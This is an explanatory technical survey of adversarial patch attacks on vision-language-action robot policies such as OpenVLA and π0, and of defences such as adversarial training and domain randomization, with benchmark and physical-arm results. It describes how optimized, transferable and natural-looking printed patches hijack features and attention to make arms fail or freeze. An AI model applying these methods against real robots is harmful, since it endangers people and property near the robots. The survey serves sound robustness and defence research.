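# Adversarial training of vision-language-action robot policies

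## How vision-language-action policies and adversarial training work

A vision-language-action policy (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Researchers usually build one by taking a model that already relates pictures to text and training it further on recordings of people steering robots through tasks. The policy can then follow plain English instructions to move a bowl or open a drawer. Like image-recognition networks, it can give badly wrong outputs when someone makes a small, deliberately chosen change to the picture. Adversarial training tries to remove this weakness by training the model on inputs altered, within stated limits, to make the current model do as badly as possible.

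An adversarial patch is a printable pattern optimized to make a policy fail when the pattern appears in the camera's view. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) tested one in simulation on the VLA OpenVLA, using tasks in which a robot arm is told to put a bowl on a plate. They pasted a square of 50 by 50 pixels into a camera image of 224 by 224, covering about 5% of its area, but did not print the square or try it on a physical arm. OpenVLA completed 85.9% of the tasks without a square, 65.2% with a square of random noise, and none with the optimized patch. The two squares were the same size, so hiding part of the scene explains only some of the failure, and the rest comes from the optimized pattern.

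### From camera image to arm movement

Researchers often test attacks and defences on OpenVLA, largely because anyone can download it. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) lists it as the first fully open-source VLA with 7 billion parameters. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) describes it as taking only the current image and the instruction at each time step.

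The image goes first to the vision encoder, the part of a VLA that turns an image into the feature vectors the rest of the network reads. According to the paper that introduced the model, *OpenVLA* (2024), this encoder has about 600 million parameters and consists of two networks working side by side. SigLIP supplies features tied to the meaning of objects, and DINOv2 supplies finer spatial detail. Both divide the image into small tiles. OpenVLA joins the two feature vectors for each tile end to end, and a small two-layer network, the projector, converts the result to the vector format of the language model. One camera image becomes 256 such vectors, or visual tokens. Meanwhile a tokenizer splits the instruction into word fragments, which become vectors of the same size. The language-model backbone, Llama 2, processes the whole sequence and outputs an action. Xu and colleagues write the step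 as

$$A = f(\mathcal{E}_v(v),\ \mathcal{E}_t(t))$$

where $v$ is the image, $t$ the instruction, $\mathcal{E}_v$ the vision encoder with its projector, $\mathcal{E}_t$ the language encoder, $f$ the backbone and $A$ the action. Any change to the picture can reach the action only through $\mathcal{E}_v$, which is why some defences retrain the encoder and leave everything else alone.

The action has seven numbers: three shift the gripper, three rotate it and one opens or closes it. A language model outputs tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so OpenVLA has to express these numbers as tokens. It divides the usual range of each number (from the 1st to the 99th percentile in the training data) into 256 equal bins and reassigns the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary to represent the bins. If movement along one axis usually ranged from −2.56 to +2.56 centimetres per step, each bin would cover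 0.2 millimetres. The policy generates the seven tokens one after another and completes about six actions a second on a high-end consumer graphics card.

OpenVLA is trained by behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. For each moment in 970,000 recorded demonstrations, training adjusts the weights to make the demonstrated action tokens more probable. The vision encoder had to be trained too. In early trials with two precursor models, policies succeeded 80.0% of the time with a retrained encoder and 46.7% with a frozen one. Any defence that alters the encoder therefore changes a part that strongly affects clean success, the percentage of tasks completed with no attack or disturbance.

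Other VLAs produce continuous values instead of tokens. The best-known is π0, which Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, built from a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model and a 300-million-parameter "action expert". It takes two or three camera images, the instruction and the arm's joint angles, and it outputs a chunk of 50 future actions at once. It does so by flow matching, a method that turns random noise into an action in several small steps. In training, one takes a demonstrated chunk $A$, draws random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, and mixes them:

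$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau = 0$ the mixture is pure noise and at $\tau = 1$ it is the demonstrated chunk. The network $v_\theta$ receives the mixture and the observation $o$, and training pushes its output towards the direction that leads from the noise to the action:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o) - (A - \epsilon) \big\|^2$$

To act, π0 draws fresh noise and applies $A^{\tau+0.1} = A^{\tau} + 0.1\,v_\theta(A^{\tau}, o)$ ten times. If the network output exactly $A - \epsilon$ every time, ten tenths of that difference would carry $\epsilon$ to $A$. (Black and colleagues print the training target as $\epsilon - A$. That sign does not fit their own update rule, and later papers have copied it.)

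OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA also come up often. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) introduced OpenVLA-OFT in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, keeping OpenVLA's pretrained network but changing how it outputs actions. The model predicts a chunk of eight actions in a single pass, as continuous values, and learns by minimizing their absolute difference from the demonstrated actions. It generates actions about 26 times as fast as the original. SmolVLA, from Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues (2025), has only 450 million parameters, about 100 million of them in a flow-matching action expert. They trained only that expert and kept the vision-language model frozen. OpenVLA-OFT is larger and SmolVLA smaller than most VLA backbones, which *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) puts at between 2 and 4 billion parameters.

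How a policy produces actions probably has some effect on its robustness. In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested released models under 17 kinds of disturbance, including image noise, altered lighting, reworded instructions and errors added to the actions. π0 scored 5.1 percentage points higher than π0-FAST, which has the same backbone but outputs discrete tokens, and 27.9 points higher than OpenVLA. Most of OpenVLA's deficit must therefore come from something other than how it produces actions, and Guo and colleagues suspect its smaller and less varied training data.

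### Why one wrong movement changes the next image

Robot control is a closed loop. Unlike an image classifier's label, a policy's action affects the next image it receives, because the action moves the arm and changes what the camera records. If the gripper drifts two centimetres too far left, the next image shows it there, perhaps in a position that no demonstration contains. Behaviour cloning gives the policy little guidance for such an image, so the next action is more likely to be wrong too.

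A policy takes many more wrong actions if it cannot recover from its mistakes. Suppose a task takes 200 steps, and at each step on the familiar path the policy has a 0.1% chance of a wrong action. If the arm recovered at once from every mistake, the expected number of wrong actions would be 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. If the first mistake threw the arm off course for good, every later action would also be wrong. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, and the expected number of wrong actions would be about 19. Doubling the task to 400 steps would double the expected number with instant recovery, to 0.4, but nearly quadruple the number without recovery, to about 71.

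*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) states that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's path can, in the worst case, make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in expectation over $T$ steps. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the learner's inability to recover from mistakes. Ross and colleagues show that the expected number of mistakes need only grow in proportion to $T$ if an expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps and also labels the states the learner reaches during training. Existing VLAs differ considerably in how well they recover. Kim and colleagues watched π0 retry a grasp it had missed, while another VLA, RDT-1B, missed a bowl and then poured ingredients into empty space.

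*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves a worse result for continuous actions. For some control systems, the error of any smooth, deterministic imitator that learns from demonstrations alone grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the system damps out small disturbances. This bound need not apply to policies that generate actions by diffusion (a close relative of flow matching) or execute them in chunks, and such policies accumulated less error in the researchers' simulation of one such system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) starts from the same result and studies chunking as a remedy. Consistent with this, OpenVLA's success on long simulated tasks rose from 53.7% to 86.5% when Kim and colleagues gave it eight-action chunks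 and single-pass output, although they made both changes together and did not separate their effects on success.

Chunking lets an attack on one image affect several actions. On a physical arm, Shukor and colleagues ran all 50 actions of a chunk before taking another image. At 30 actions a second, one misleading image would determine about 1.7 seconds of movement.

A patch is also worse than an occasional mistake, because it stays in view and raises the chance of a mistake at every step. In the 200-step example, if a patch raised that chance from 0.1% to 1%, the probability of a run without any mistakes would fall from 82% to 13%. A defence may therefore remove much of a patch's effect on each image and still leave a large share of tasks failing.

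### Adversarial training: a search inside a search

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a training input, $y$ the correct output, $\theta$ the network's weights, and $L$ the loss, which grows as the network's output departs from $y$. The perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ contains the changes that the designer assumes an attacker can make. The inner maximum selects the change $\delta$ that most harms the network with its current weights. The expectation averages that worst-case loss over the training data $\mathcal{D}$, and the outer minimum means that training searches for the weights that make this average as small as possible. Ordinary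 training is the special case in which $\mathcal{S}$ allows no change. Domain randomization, which alters inputs at random, replaces the maximum with a random draw from $\mathcal{S}$.

For a VLA, $x$ is typically a camera image with its instruction, $y$ is the demonstrated action, and $L$ is the loss from ordinary training. A patch replaces pixels instead of adding to them, so $x+\delta$ becomes $(1-p)\odot x + p\odot\delta$, where the mask $p$ equals 1 inside the square and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For the formula to apply, $y$ must still be the right action after the change, which is a reasonable assumption if the square is on a bare stretch of table but doubtful if it covers the bowl.

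No formula yields the worst $\delta$ for a deep network, so one has to search for it. The standard search is projected gradient ascent, usually under the name projected gradient descent or PGD. Training normally computes how the loss would change with each weight. The same machinery can compute how it would change with each pixel, and the search then nudges every pixel in the harmful direction:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y))\big)$$

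The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the result to the permitted set if it falls outside. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8 out of 255 and took seven steps of size 2 from a random starting point. Without the random start, a pixel value of 100 whose gradient stays positive rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would make it 110, but the projection returns it to 108. With a patch, only the pixels inside the square change, and the projection just keeps their values within the valid brightness range.

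The outer update is ordinary training on the altered input. It holds $\delta$ fixed, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Danskin's theorem shows that, for smooth functions, this step also reduces the worst-case loss if the inner search found a true maximum. Neural networks don't strictly meet either condition, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case loss fell steadily in practice. The inner search then starts again on the next batch of images, using the new weights. With seven search steps, each weight update takes about eight gradient computations instead of the one needed in ordinary training, which is a serious computational burden for a network with billions of parameters.

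Adversarial training predates the formula. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made it computationally practical with the fast gradient sign method, which finds each attack in a single step. They argued that networks are fragile because they behave almost linearly, so thousands of tiny pixel changes, each aligned with the network's weights, add up to a large change in the output. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images of handwritten digits raised a network's accuracy under their attack from 10.6% to 82.1%.

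Mądry and colleagues then found that, when larger changes were allowed, networks trained against the one-step search had no resistance to a multi-step one. Their own hardened CIFAR-10 network was more resistant, but its accuracy on clean images was 87.3%, against 95.2% after ordinary training. It correctly classified 86.0% of the images produced by a seven-step search on an ordinarily trained copy of the network. Running the same search on the hardened network itself reduced its accuracy to 50.0%, and a 20-step search reduced it to 45.8%. In robotics terms, the 86.0% comes from a fixed attack, optimized against the original policy and then tried on the hardened one, and the lower figures come from an adaptive attack, optimized afresh against the hardened policy. The gap is large enough that a reported gain in robustness is hard to interpret without knowing which kind of attack was used to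 measure it.

Robots add a difficulty that image classifiers did not have, because the loss in the formula scores one prediction, while a robot succeeds or fails over a whole episode. Guo and colleagues note that long tasks, sparse rewards and complicated physics make it hard to estimate how much a single bad action will affect the outcome. They use the flow-matching loss as a proxy and run projected gradient steps on it to search for the most damaging error in the action instead of the image. A policy hardened against such a proxy has a lower worst-case loss on frames from the demonstrations, but one has to run the policy to find out whether it completes more tasks.

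### LIBERO, the usual test

Most of those runs take place in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) created to study robots that learn one task after another. It has 130 tasks, but VLA research generally uses 40 of them, divided into four suites of ten. In Spatial, the robot must put a bowl on a plate, choosing between two identical bowls by their location. In Object, the robot must pick up and place a different item in each task. In Goal, the objects and layout stay the same, but what the robot must do with them changes. Tasks in Long require longer sequences of actions. Each task comes with 50 demonstrations recorded by people steering the simulated arm. The simulator determines success by checking logical conditions, such as whether the bowl is on the plate, so runs get no partial credit.

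*OpenVLA* set out the usual protocol, which Xu and colleagues followed. Evaluators run the policy 50 times on each task, for a total of 500 runs per suite, and repeat the whole evaluation with three random seeds. Attacked success is the percentage of tasks completed in the same kind of test under a stated attack.

| Policy | Parameters | How it produces actions | Actions per prediction | Average clean success on LIBERO |
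|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | Discrete tokens, one by one | 1 | 76.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | Continuous values, single pass | 8 | 97.1% |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | Flow matching, 10 steps | 50 | 94.2% |
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | Flow matching, 10 steps | 50 | 87.3% |

These averages are only partly comparable. OpenVLA uses one fixed camera, while OpenVLA-OFT scored 97.1% with a second camera on the wrist and readings of the arm's own position. Kim and colleagues also tested several saved versions of each policy and reported the best one, which slightly inflates the score. They quote 94.2% for π0, but Shukor and colleagues list 86.0%, and Xu and colleagues, who used one π0 model for all four suites, averaged about 85% in their clean runs. The only reliable baseline for a hardened policy is the unhardened one from the same experiment.

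Differences in success rate can also be due to chance. For a policy that succeeds about 85% of the time, 500 runs give a standard error of roughly 1.6 percentage points, so two policies tested once on a single suite need to differ by more than about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. SmolVLA was tested with ten runs per task, or 100 per suite, which raises that threshold to about 10 points.

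## What an attacker can change in the camera image

A success rate under attack means little without the perturbation set, which defines the changes the attacker can make. Most attacks on a VLA's camera image either change every pixel slightly or replace a small area with an arbitrary pattern, and the two require different kinds of access to the robot. Altered lighting, interference with the camera's sensor and reworded instructions need separate perturbation sets.

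### Every pixel slightly, or a small area completely

Mądry and colleagues put a limit on the change to each pixel value:

$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{pixel}}=\{\delta : |\delta_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{for every pixel value } i\}$$

With $\epsilon$ = 2/255, the change is too small for a person to notice. The attacker has to alter the image between the camera and the policy, which requires control of the robot's software or its camera link, because placing an object in the room can't produce such a change. Xu and colleagues consider this kind of attack often impractical for physical systems, so they use patches instead.

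To use a patch, an attacker only has to put a printed card where the camera can see it. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, write the resulting image at time step $t$ as

$$\tilde{x}_t = (1-M_t)\odot x_t + M_t\odot R_t(\delta)$$

The pattern $\delta$ still replaces pixels of the camera image $x_t$, but $R_t$ shifts, skews or rotates the pattern in each frame, and the mask $M_t$ moves with it.

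The usual patch is 50 by 50 pixels, or 5% of the image. Each pixel has three colour values, so the attacker can set 7,500 values freely. Under the pixel limit, the attacker could change all 150,528 values in the image, but each by less than 1% of its range. Each attack allows changes that the other doesn't, so a policy trained to resist one may still fail under the other.

A printed pattern also has to work on every frame, whereas the adversarial training formula allows a new worst change for each image. The two problems are related by

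$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(\theta,x,\delta)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta,x,\delta)\big]$$

The attacker must use one card for all images on the left-hand side, but can redraw it for each image on the right-hand side. Training against the right-hand side would therefore also cover the single card if the search found true maxima, but it trains the policy against a stronger attack than a real card allows.

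An attacker's pattern does not have to be a flat square. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a pattern wrapped around a sphere in the robot's workspace, which shows a different side to each camera. A defender would have to render the object in a simulator to reproduce this effect, because pasting squares onto recorded frames cannot.

### Attacks on actions, features and attention

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, devised some of the earliest patch attacks on VLAs, targeting the action output directly. Any wrong label is enough to fool an image classifier, but a wrong token from OpenVLA may stand for a neighbouring action bin, in which case the arm would move almost as before.

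Wang and colleagues' Untargeted Action Discrepancy Attack (UADA) pushes each chosen number in the robot's action towards whichever end of its range is further from the correct value. If a number can run from −1 to +1 and the correct value is +0.3, the attack pushes it towards −1. The Untargeted Position-aware Attack (UPA) targets only the three numbers that shift the gripper, and turns its direction of travel away from the correct one. In the Targeted Manipulation Attack (TMA), the attacker picks a particular action for the robot to perform. Wang and colleagues report that failures rose by as much as 100% in simulation and 43% on a physical arm.

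All three attacks need the weights of the whole network, because the optimization traces the action back through the language model to the pixels. The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) of Xu and colleagues needs only the encoders' weights. It makes each image tile's feature vector differ as much as possible from the vector without the patch, and it disturbs how closely those vectors match the words of the instruction. The calculation doesn't use the action, so the attacker doesn't need to know what kind of arm the policy controls.

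The choice of attack makes little difference against undefended OpenVLA. OpenVLA's average success rate over the four LIBERO suites was 2.6% under UADA, 2.6% under UPA and 0% under EDPA. The choice matters more to a defender, who has to generate patches throughout training. EDPA patches require gradients through only the vision encoder instead of the whole network, but training only on EDPA patches leaves out patches chosen for their effect on the action.

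Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, attack an intermediate step, the attention inside the language model. Each token collects information from other tokens as a weighted average, and the weights, called attention, sum to one. The tokens that determine the action collect visual information this way, so if most of their weight goes to the patch, little remains for the bowl and the gripper. Zhang and colleagues call this action-to-vision attention hijacking.

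Zhang and colleagues' attack, Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD), uses a patch that draws the policy's attention and also disturbs the image features and their match with the instruction. Attention maps from attacked runs show attention concentrated on the patch from start to finish. These maps cannot prove that the shift in attention causes the failures, because the same patch also damages the features. Zhang and colleagues provide stronger evidence with a patch optimized for attention alone, which also raised the failure rate, although the full attack did more harm. If they are right that the shift in attention causes failures, a defender needs training patches that attract attention, and should check where the hardened policy's attention goes as well as whether its features look normal.

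### How far undefended policies fall

The table gives average success over the four LIBERO suites. The AGSD column comes from Zhang and colleagues and the others from Xu and colleagues. The two teams' clean results differ by at most about two points.

| Policy | No patch | Random noise patch | EDPA | AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% | 2.3% |
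| π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% | 37.5% |

OpenVLA failed every task in every suite under EDPA. The other two policies did better, particularly on short tasks. OpenVLA-OFT completed 60.3% of Spatial runs but only 13.6% of Long ones, and π0 completed 70.2% of Spatial runs and 29.3% of Long ones. The basic result seems solid, because separate experiments in *Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) produced similar completion rates: 9% for OpenVLA-OFT on Long, 20% for OpenVLA-OFT on Goal (Xu and colleagues had 19.2%), and 0.8% for the original OpenVLA on Long.

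The gap between EDPA and AGSD is less certain. Zhang and colleagues' EDPA figures for OpenVLA-OFT and π0 match Xu and colleagues' to the decimal, including the standard deviations, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied them instead of rerunning the attack. They also present the 2.3% as evidence that a patch made for one model works on another, but they show patches optimized on OpenVLA-OFT itself, so it's unclear which patches produced the figure.

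On a physical PiPER arm, a printed AGSD patch reduced average success on three tasks from 72% to 23%. The largest drop was in stacking, from 66% to 14%. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 trials per condition and varied the camera's position. They don't report a success rate for a harmless print of the same size, so some of the drop may come simply from the presence of an unfamiliar object.

Xu and colleagues' optimized patches looked like robot arms, more so for OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT than for π0. They guess that the vision encoder overfits to the appearance of arms, which may explain why OpenVLA's performance falls furthest. Robot datasets are small compared with collections of internet images, and most of their pictures come from a camera beside the robot, with the arm filling much of the view. π0 had wrist-camera images from the start of its robot training, while OpenVLA-OFT added them only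 after OpenVLA's encoder had learned from the narrower set.

This guess fits the ranking in the table, but so do several other explanations. The policies also differ in training data, backbones and how they produce actions, and a second camera may help simply by supplying another view. A patch also doesn't have to look like an arm to work, since Lu and colleagues' patches don't and still defeat OpenVLA. If the guess is correct, adding patches to the usual recordings would solve only part of the problem. The training set would also need more wrist-camera images and more variety in how the arm looks.

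### Attackers who know less about the policy

An attacker who cannot access the robot's policy may still be able to download a related one. Lu and colleagues optimized patches on OpenVLA and tested them on policies they treated as unknown. The task success rate fell from 98.25% to 5.75% on a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on all four suites together, and from 97% to 43.5% on versions trained separately on each suite. On π0, which does not descend from OpenVLA, it fell only from 92% to 86%. Each average comes from 400 runs, so the small drop on π0 is probably real, but the 2.5-point lead over the best older attack could easily be due to chance.

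The patches also work on related policies because those policies represent images in similar ways. Lu and colleagues found that a linear map from one model's visual features accounted for about 65% of the variation in another's, so a pattern that shifts one model's features tends to shift the other's. They also tried to make the patches work on policies hardened against attack. While optimizing a patch, they roughly imitated adversarial training by letting small changes elsewhere in the image counteract it. Leaving this step out raised success from 61.5% to 62.25%, too small a change to show that the step helped.

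Patch size had a much larger effect. The separately trained versions of OpenVLA-OFT were tested with patches optimized on an OpenVLA model trained on real-robot recordings. The success rate was 79.75% when the patch covered 3% of the image, 61.5% at 5%, 39% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%. Researchers customarily use 5%, but an attacker can print a larger patch. A training set should therefore vary the patch size and include patches optimized on any public model from which the policy is derived.

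An attacker may also see only the beginning of a task. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026; not the team behind UADA) gave the attacker the first 10 to 40 frames of runs that could last 220 to 520 steps. The attacker could still use internal information from the model. They placed a patch covering about 3.5% of the image where the instruction's words directed the most attention in the last frame seen, and optimized it to pull attention away from the named objects and bend the gripper's path.

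When the new attack made its patches from 30 frames, OpenVLA's average success rate was 19%, compared with about 41% for UADA patches made from the same frames. With ten frames, the new attack also left the rate at about 41%. These percentages probably count only runs that the policy completes without a patch, because the rate on Long with ten-frame UADA patches was 88%, while OpenVLA normally completes only about 54% of runs there. In tests on a physical arm, an 18-centimetre printed card reduced success from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition.

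The patch's position contributed to the damage, since the same attack did less harm on the Goal suite when the patch was placed at random. A defender who pastes training patches at random positions will therefore miss many of the most harmful ones. The search during training should cover the patch's position as well as its pattern, while keeping the patch off the objects the robot has to handle. Each of these patches took under a minute to make on one high-end processor, so a defender could make many of them.

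The patches so far look like coloured noise or odd machine parts, and a person might notice and remove them. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) used an image-generating diffusion model to make patches that resemble ordinary pictures. Their attack, DURA, steers the robot towards a chosen action, such as standing still. It works whether the attacker has the policy's weights or can see only the actions the policy returns.

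DURA reduced OpenVLA's success rate on LIBERO to 0% when the attacker had the model's weights. When the attacker could see only the actions the model returned, patches made on the simulation-trained model reduced it to 14%. The success rate was 76.5% with no picture and 60.5% with a harmless picture in the same place, so optimizing the patch accounts for most of the damage but not all of it. The policy π0-FAST fell to 0% under both kinds of access. An attacker without the weights needed about 200,000 queries per patch, which a company hosting a policy could presumably notice or limit. Han and colleagues also printed a patch and tested it on a physical Franka arm that was putting bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, resumed when they removed it, and stopped again when they put it back.

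Even when the attack set allows any pattern, the policy trains only on the patterns that the search produces, and a search over raw pixels tends to produce noisy textures. The policy could learn to ignore noisy patches and remain vulnerable to a picture of a flower. Training data should include both natural-looking adversarial patches and harmless pictures, each paired with the original correct action.

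### Failures that continue after the patch has gone

Removing a patch restores the camera image but leaves the arm and the objects where the attack put them. To measure how much this matters, Wu and colleagues saved the simulator's state during EDPA attacks on OpenVLA-OFT, removed the patch, and let the unchanged policy continue. When the patch was removed five chunks of eight actions (two seconds) after it first had a sustained effect on the actions, the policy completed only 36.2% of Long runs and 39.3% of Goal runs. It completed all of them when it continued from the matching moments of undisturbed runs.

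Large errors alone do not explain the loss. In comparison runs on Long by Wu and colleagues, the policy recovered from errors of the same size 89.9% of the time when the errors pointed in random directions and 87.0% when they always pointed the same way. Something about the path that the attack produces makes recovery harder, but the experiments do not identify what. The failed runs ended because time ran out, and no object left the workspace, so a longer time limit might have saved some of them. The original OpenVLA did worse still. It completed only 3% of Long runs after two seconds of attack, compared with 42.4% after a random patch, although this comparison rests on just 33 runs.

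These results suggest that training images should come from positions the robot reaches under attack, as well as from demonstration frames with a patch pasted on. This resembles Ross and colleagues' imitation learning method, in which an expert labels the states the learner reaches. Wu and colleagues collected such positions and trained the policy, with the patch in view, to produce the action it would have chosen without the patch. They then switched to the retrained policy partway through attacks with new EDPA patches, leaving the patch in place.

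Switching after one chunk raised success on Long from 7.7% to 47.4%, but waiting for five raised it only to 20.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on patched demonstration frames did just as well, with 48.7% and 21.8%. The test had only 26 runs per trained model, so it could have missed a modest benefit from the more elaborate training set, but it gives no reason yet to prefer that set.

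## Random variation versus worst-case search during training

Once a defender has settled on a perturbation set, training can either sample from it (domain randomization) or search it for the worst change (adversarial training). With $T(x,\delta)$ for the image $x$ after the change $\delta$, domain randomization minimizes the left-hand side below and adversarial training the right-hand side, each averaged over the training data:

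$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{S}}\big[L(\theta, T(x,\delta), y)\big]\ \le\ \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\,L(\theta, T(x,\delta), y)$$

The maximum loss is never smaller than the average, so a policy with a low worst-case loss also has a low average loss, but the reverse is not true. For example, a policy that fails in 1% of the possible lighting settings and works in all the others has an average failure rate of only 1%, but anyone who can control the lighting can make it fail every time.

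Both objectives keep the same correct action $y$ after the change. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) explains that training with random changes pushes the network to ignore the randomized property if the right answer does not depend on it. Ignoring the colour of the wall is useful, but ignoring the colour of a ball causes trouble if the instruction is to pick up the red one.

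### How much random changes miss

Goodfellow and colleagues explained the difference between random and worst-case changes with a simple weighted sum. Take an output that adds up the 150,528 pixel values of a 224 by 224 colour image, each multiplied by a weight of +0.001 or −0.001. Let each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, change by 8/255. An attacker who knows the weights raises every value with a positive weight and lowers every value with a negative one, so all the small effects add up:

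$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.7$$

With random signs, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of values:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.012$$

The worst-case shift is 388 times as large as the shift from random variation. Drawing more random images would not close this gap in any realistic training run, because the chance that a single draw reaches even a tenth of the worst-case shift is below 1 in 10³²⁶ (by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random terms).

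The ratio shrinks as the number of adjustable values falls, from about 87 for the 7,500 values in the usual patch to about 2.4 for six values. With six values, one random draw in 64 has the worst combination of signs on average, so 200 draws have a 96% chance of including it.

The figure of 388 is not an estimate for OpenVLA, because a real network is not a weighted sum. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of a gradient-sign attack than in random directions, which contradicts the assumption behind the example. But experiments do confirm that random pixel noise is a poor substitute for a search. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit classifier on random noise of the same size as the attack, and its accuracy under attack was 13.8% with one kind of noise and 9.6% with another. Accuracy was about the same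 with no noise in training, while adversarial training raised it to 82.1%.

The same is true of patches. *VLAGuard* (2026) reports a wide gap between random and optimized patches on OpenVLA, nearly the same as the one Xu and colleagues reported.

### Two early robotics studies

Roboticists first used domain randomization to train in simulation, not to defend against an attacker. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) set out to train a network to locate objects on a real table using only simulated images. The simulator's images were crude, and they varied them widely instead of making them realistic. Each image had random textures on every surface, random lights, up to ten irrelevant objects and a slightly different camera position. They hoped the network would then handle real images as one more variation.

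The method worked well enough for grasping. On 480 real webcam images, the average error in predicted position was about 1.5 centimetres, and a robot using the predictions picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts. Leaving irrelevant objects out of training raised the error in cluttered scenes from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres, but leaving out random pixel noise made almost no difference. The target objects also had random textures, so the network learned to find them by size and shape, not colour. This did not hurt performance because Tobin and colleagues used objects with different shapes.

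The same year, Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues compared random disturbances with chosen ones in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*. They trained simulated robots by reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from rewards for its own attempts. The policies took joint angles and velocities as input instead of images. At some time steps, the training method computed which small change to the robot's state would make the policy act most forcefully, and applied that change. A second set of policies received random disturbances up to the same size.

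The results were mixed. In a pole-balancing task, policies trained on chosen disturbances coped far better with random disturbances than policies trained on random ones did. Against chosen disturbances, the policies trained on them did better at the frequencies used in training, but the randomly trained policies did better when disturbances were more frequent. Both kinds of training helped a great deal with errors in the robot's mass and friction, and Mandlekar and colleagues considered it unclear whether choosing the errors helped substantially. Their chosen errors started from a random draw and added one gradient step, so the two kinds of training were not very different. Mandlekar and colleagues also kept only the best of 15 trained policies of each type because results varied widely between runs.

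### Changes with only a few parameters

When a perturbation set has few dimensions, the worst case is easy to find, but a typical change can still be much less harmful. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) showed this for image classifiers in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, where they rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them horizontally and vertically by up to about 10%. Their normally trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 92.6% of unchanged images and 60.9% of randomly changed ones. Keeping the worst of ten random changes per image lowered accuracy to 20.1%, and searching all 775 combinations on a grid lowered it to 2.8%. Following the gradient lowered it only to 62.7%, because the loss has many small peaks where the search gets stuck.

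They then trained networks in two ways, with one random change per image or with the worst of ten random changes. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy under the grid search was 32.9% after random training and 52.8% after worst-of-ten training. Accuracy on unchanged photographs was also higher with worst-of-ten training, at 76.1% against 66.0%. Random training surely included many harmful rotations, since the set of possible changes is so small. It probably did worse because averaging gives those rotations little weight, so training does little to correct the errors they cause. Worst-of-ten training took about six times as long.

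Robot policies show a similar gap between typical and worst-case lighting. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) described a lamp by four numbers: two for its position, one for its intensity and one for the radius of the lit area. It searched for harmful settings with an evolution strategy, which tries a batch of settings, shifts towards those that did the most harm and repeats. The search ran for 50 rounds of ten settings each and needed only the policy's outputs. Limits on the lamp ruled out settings that would black out or overexpose the picture.

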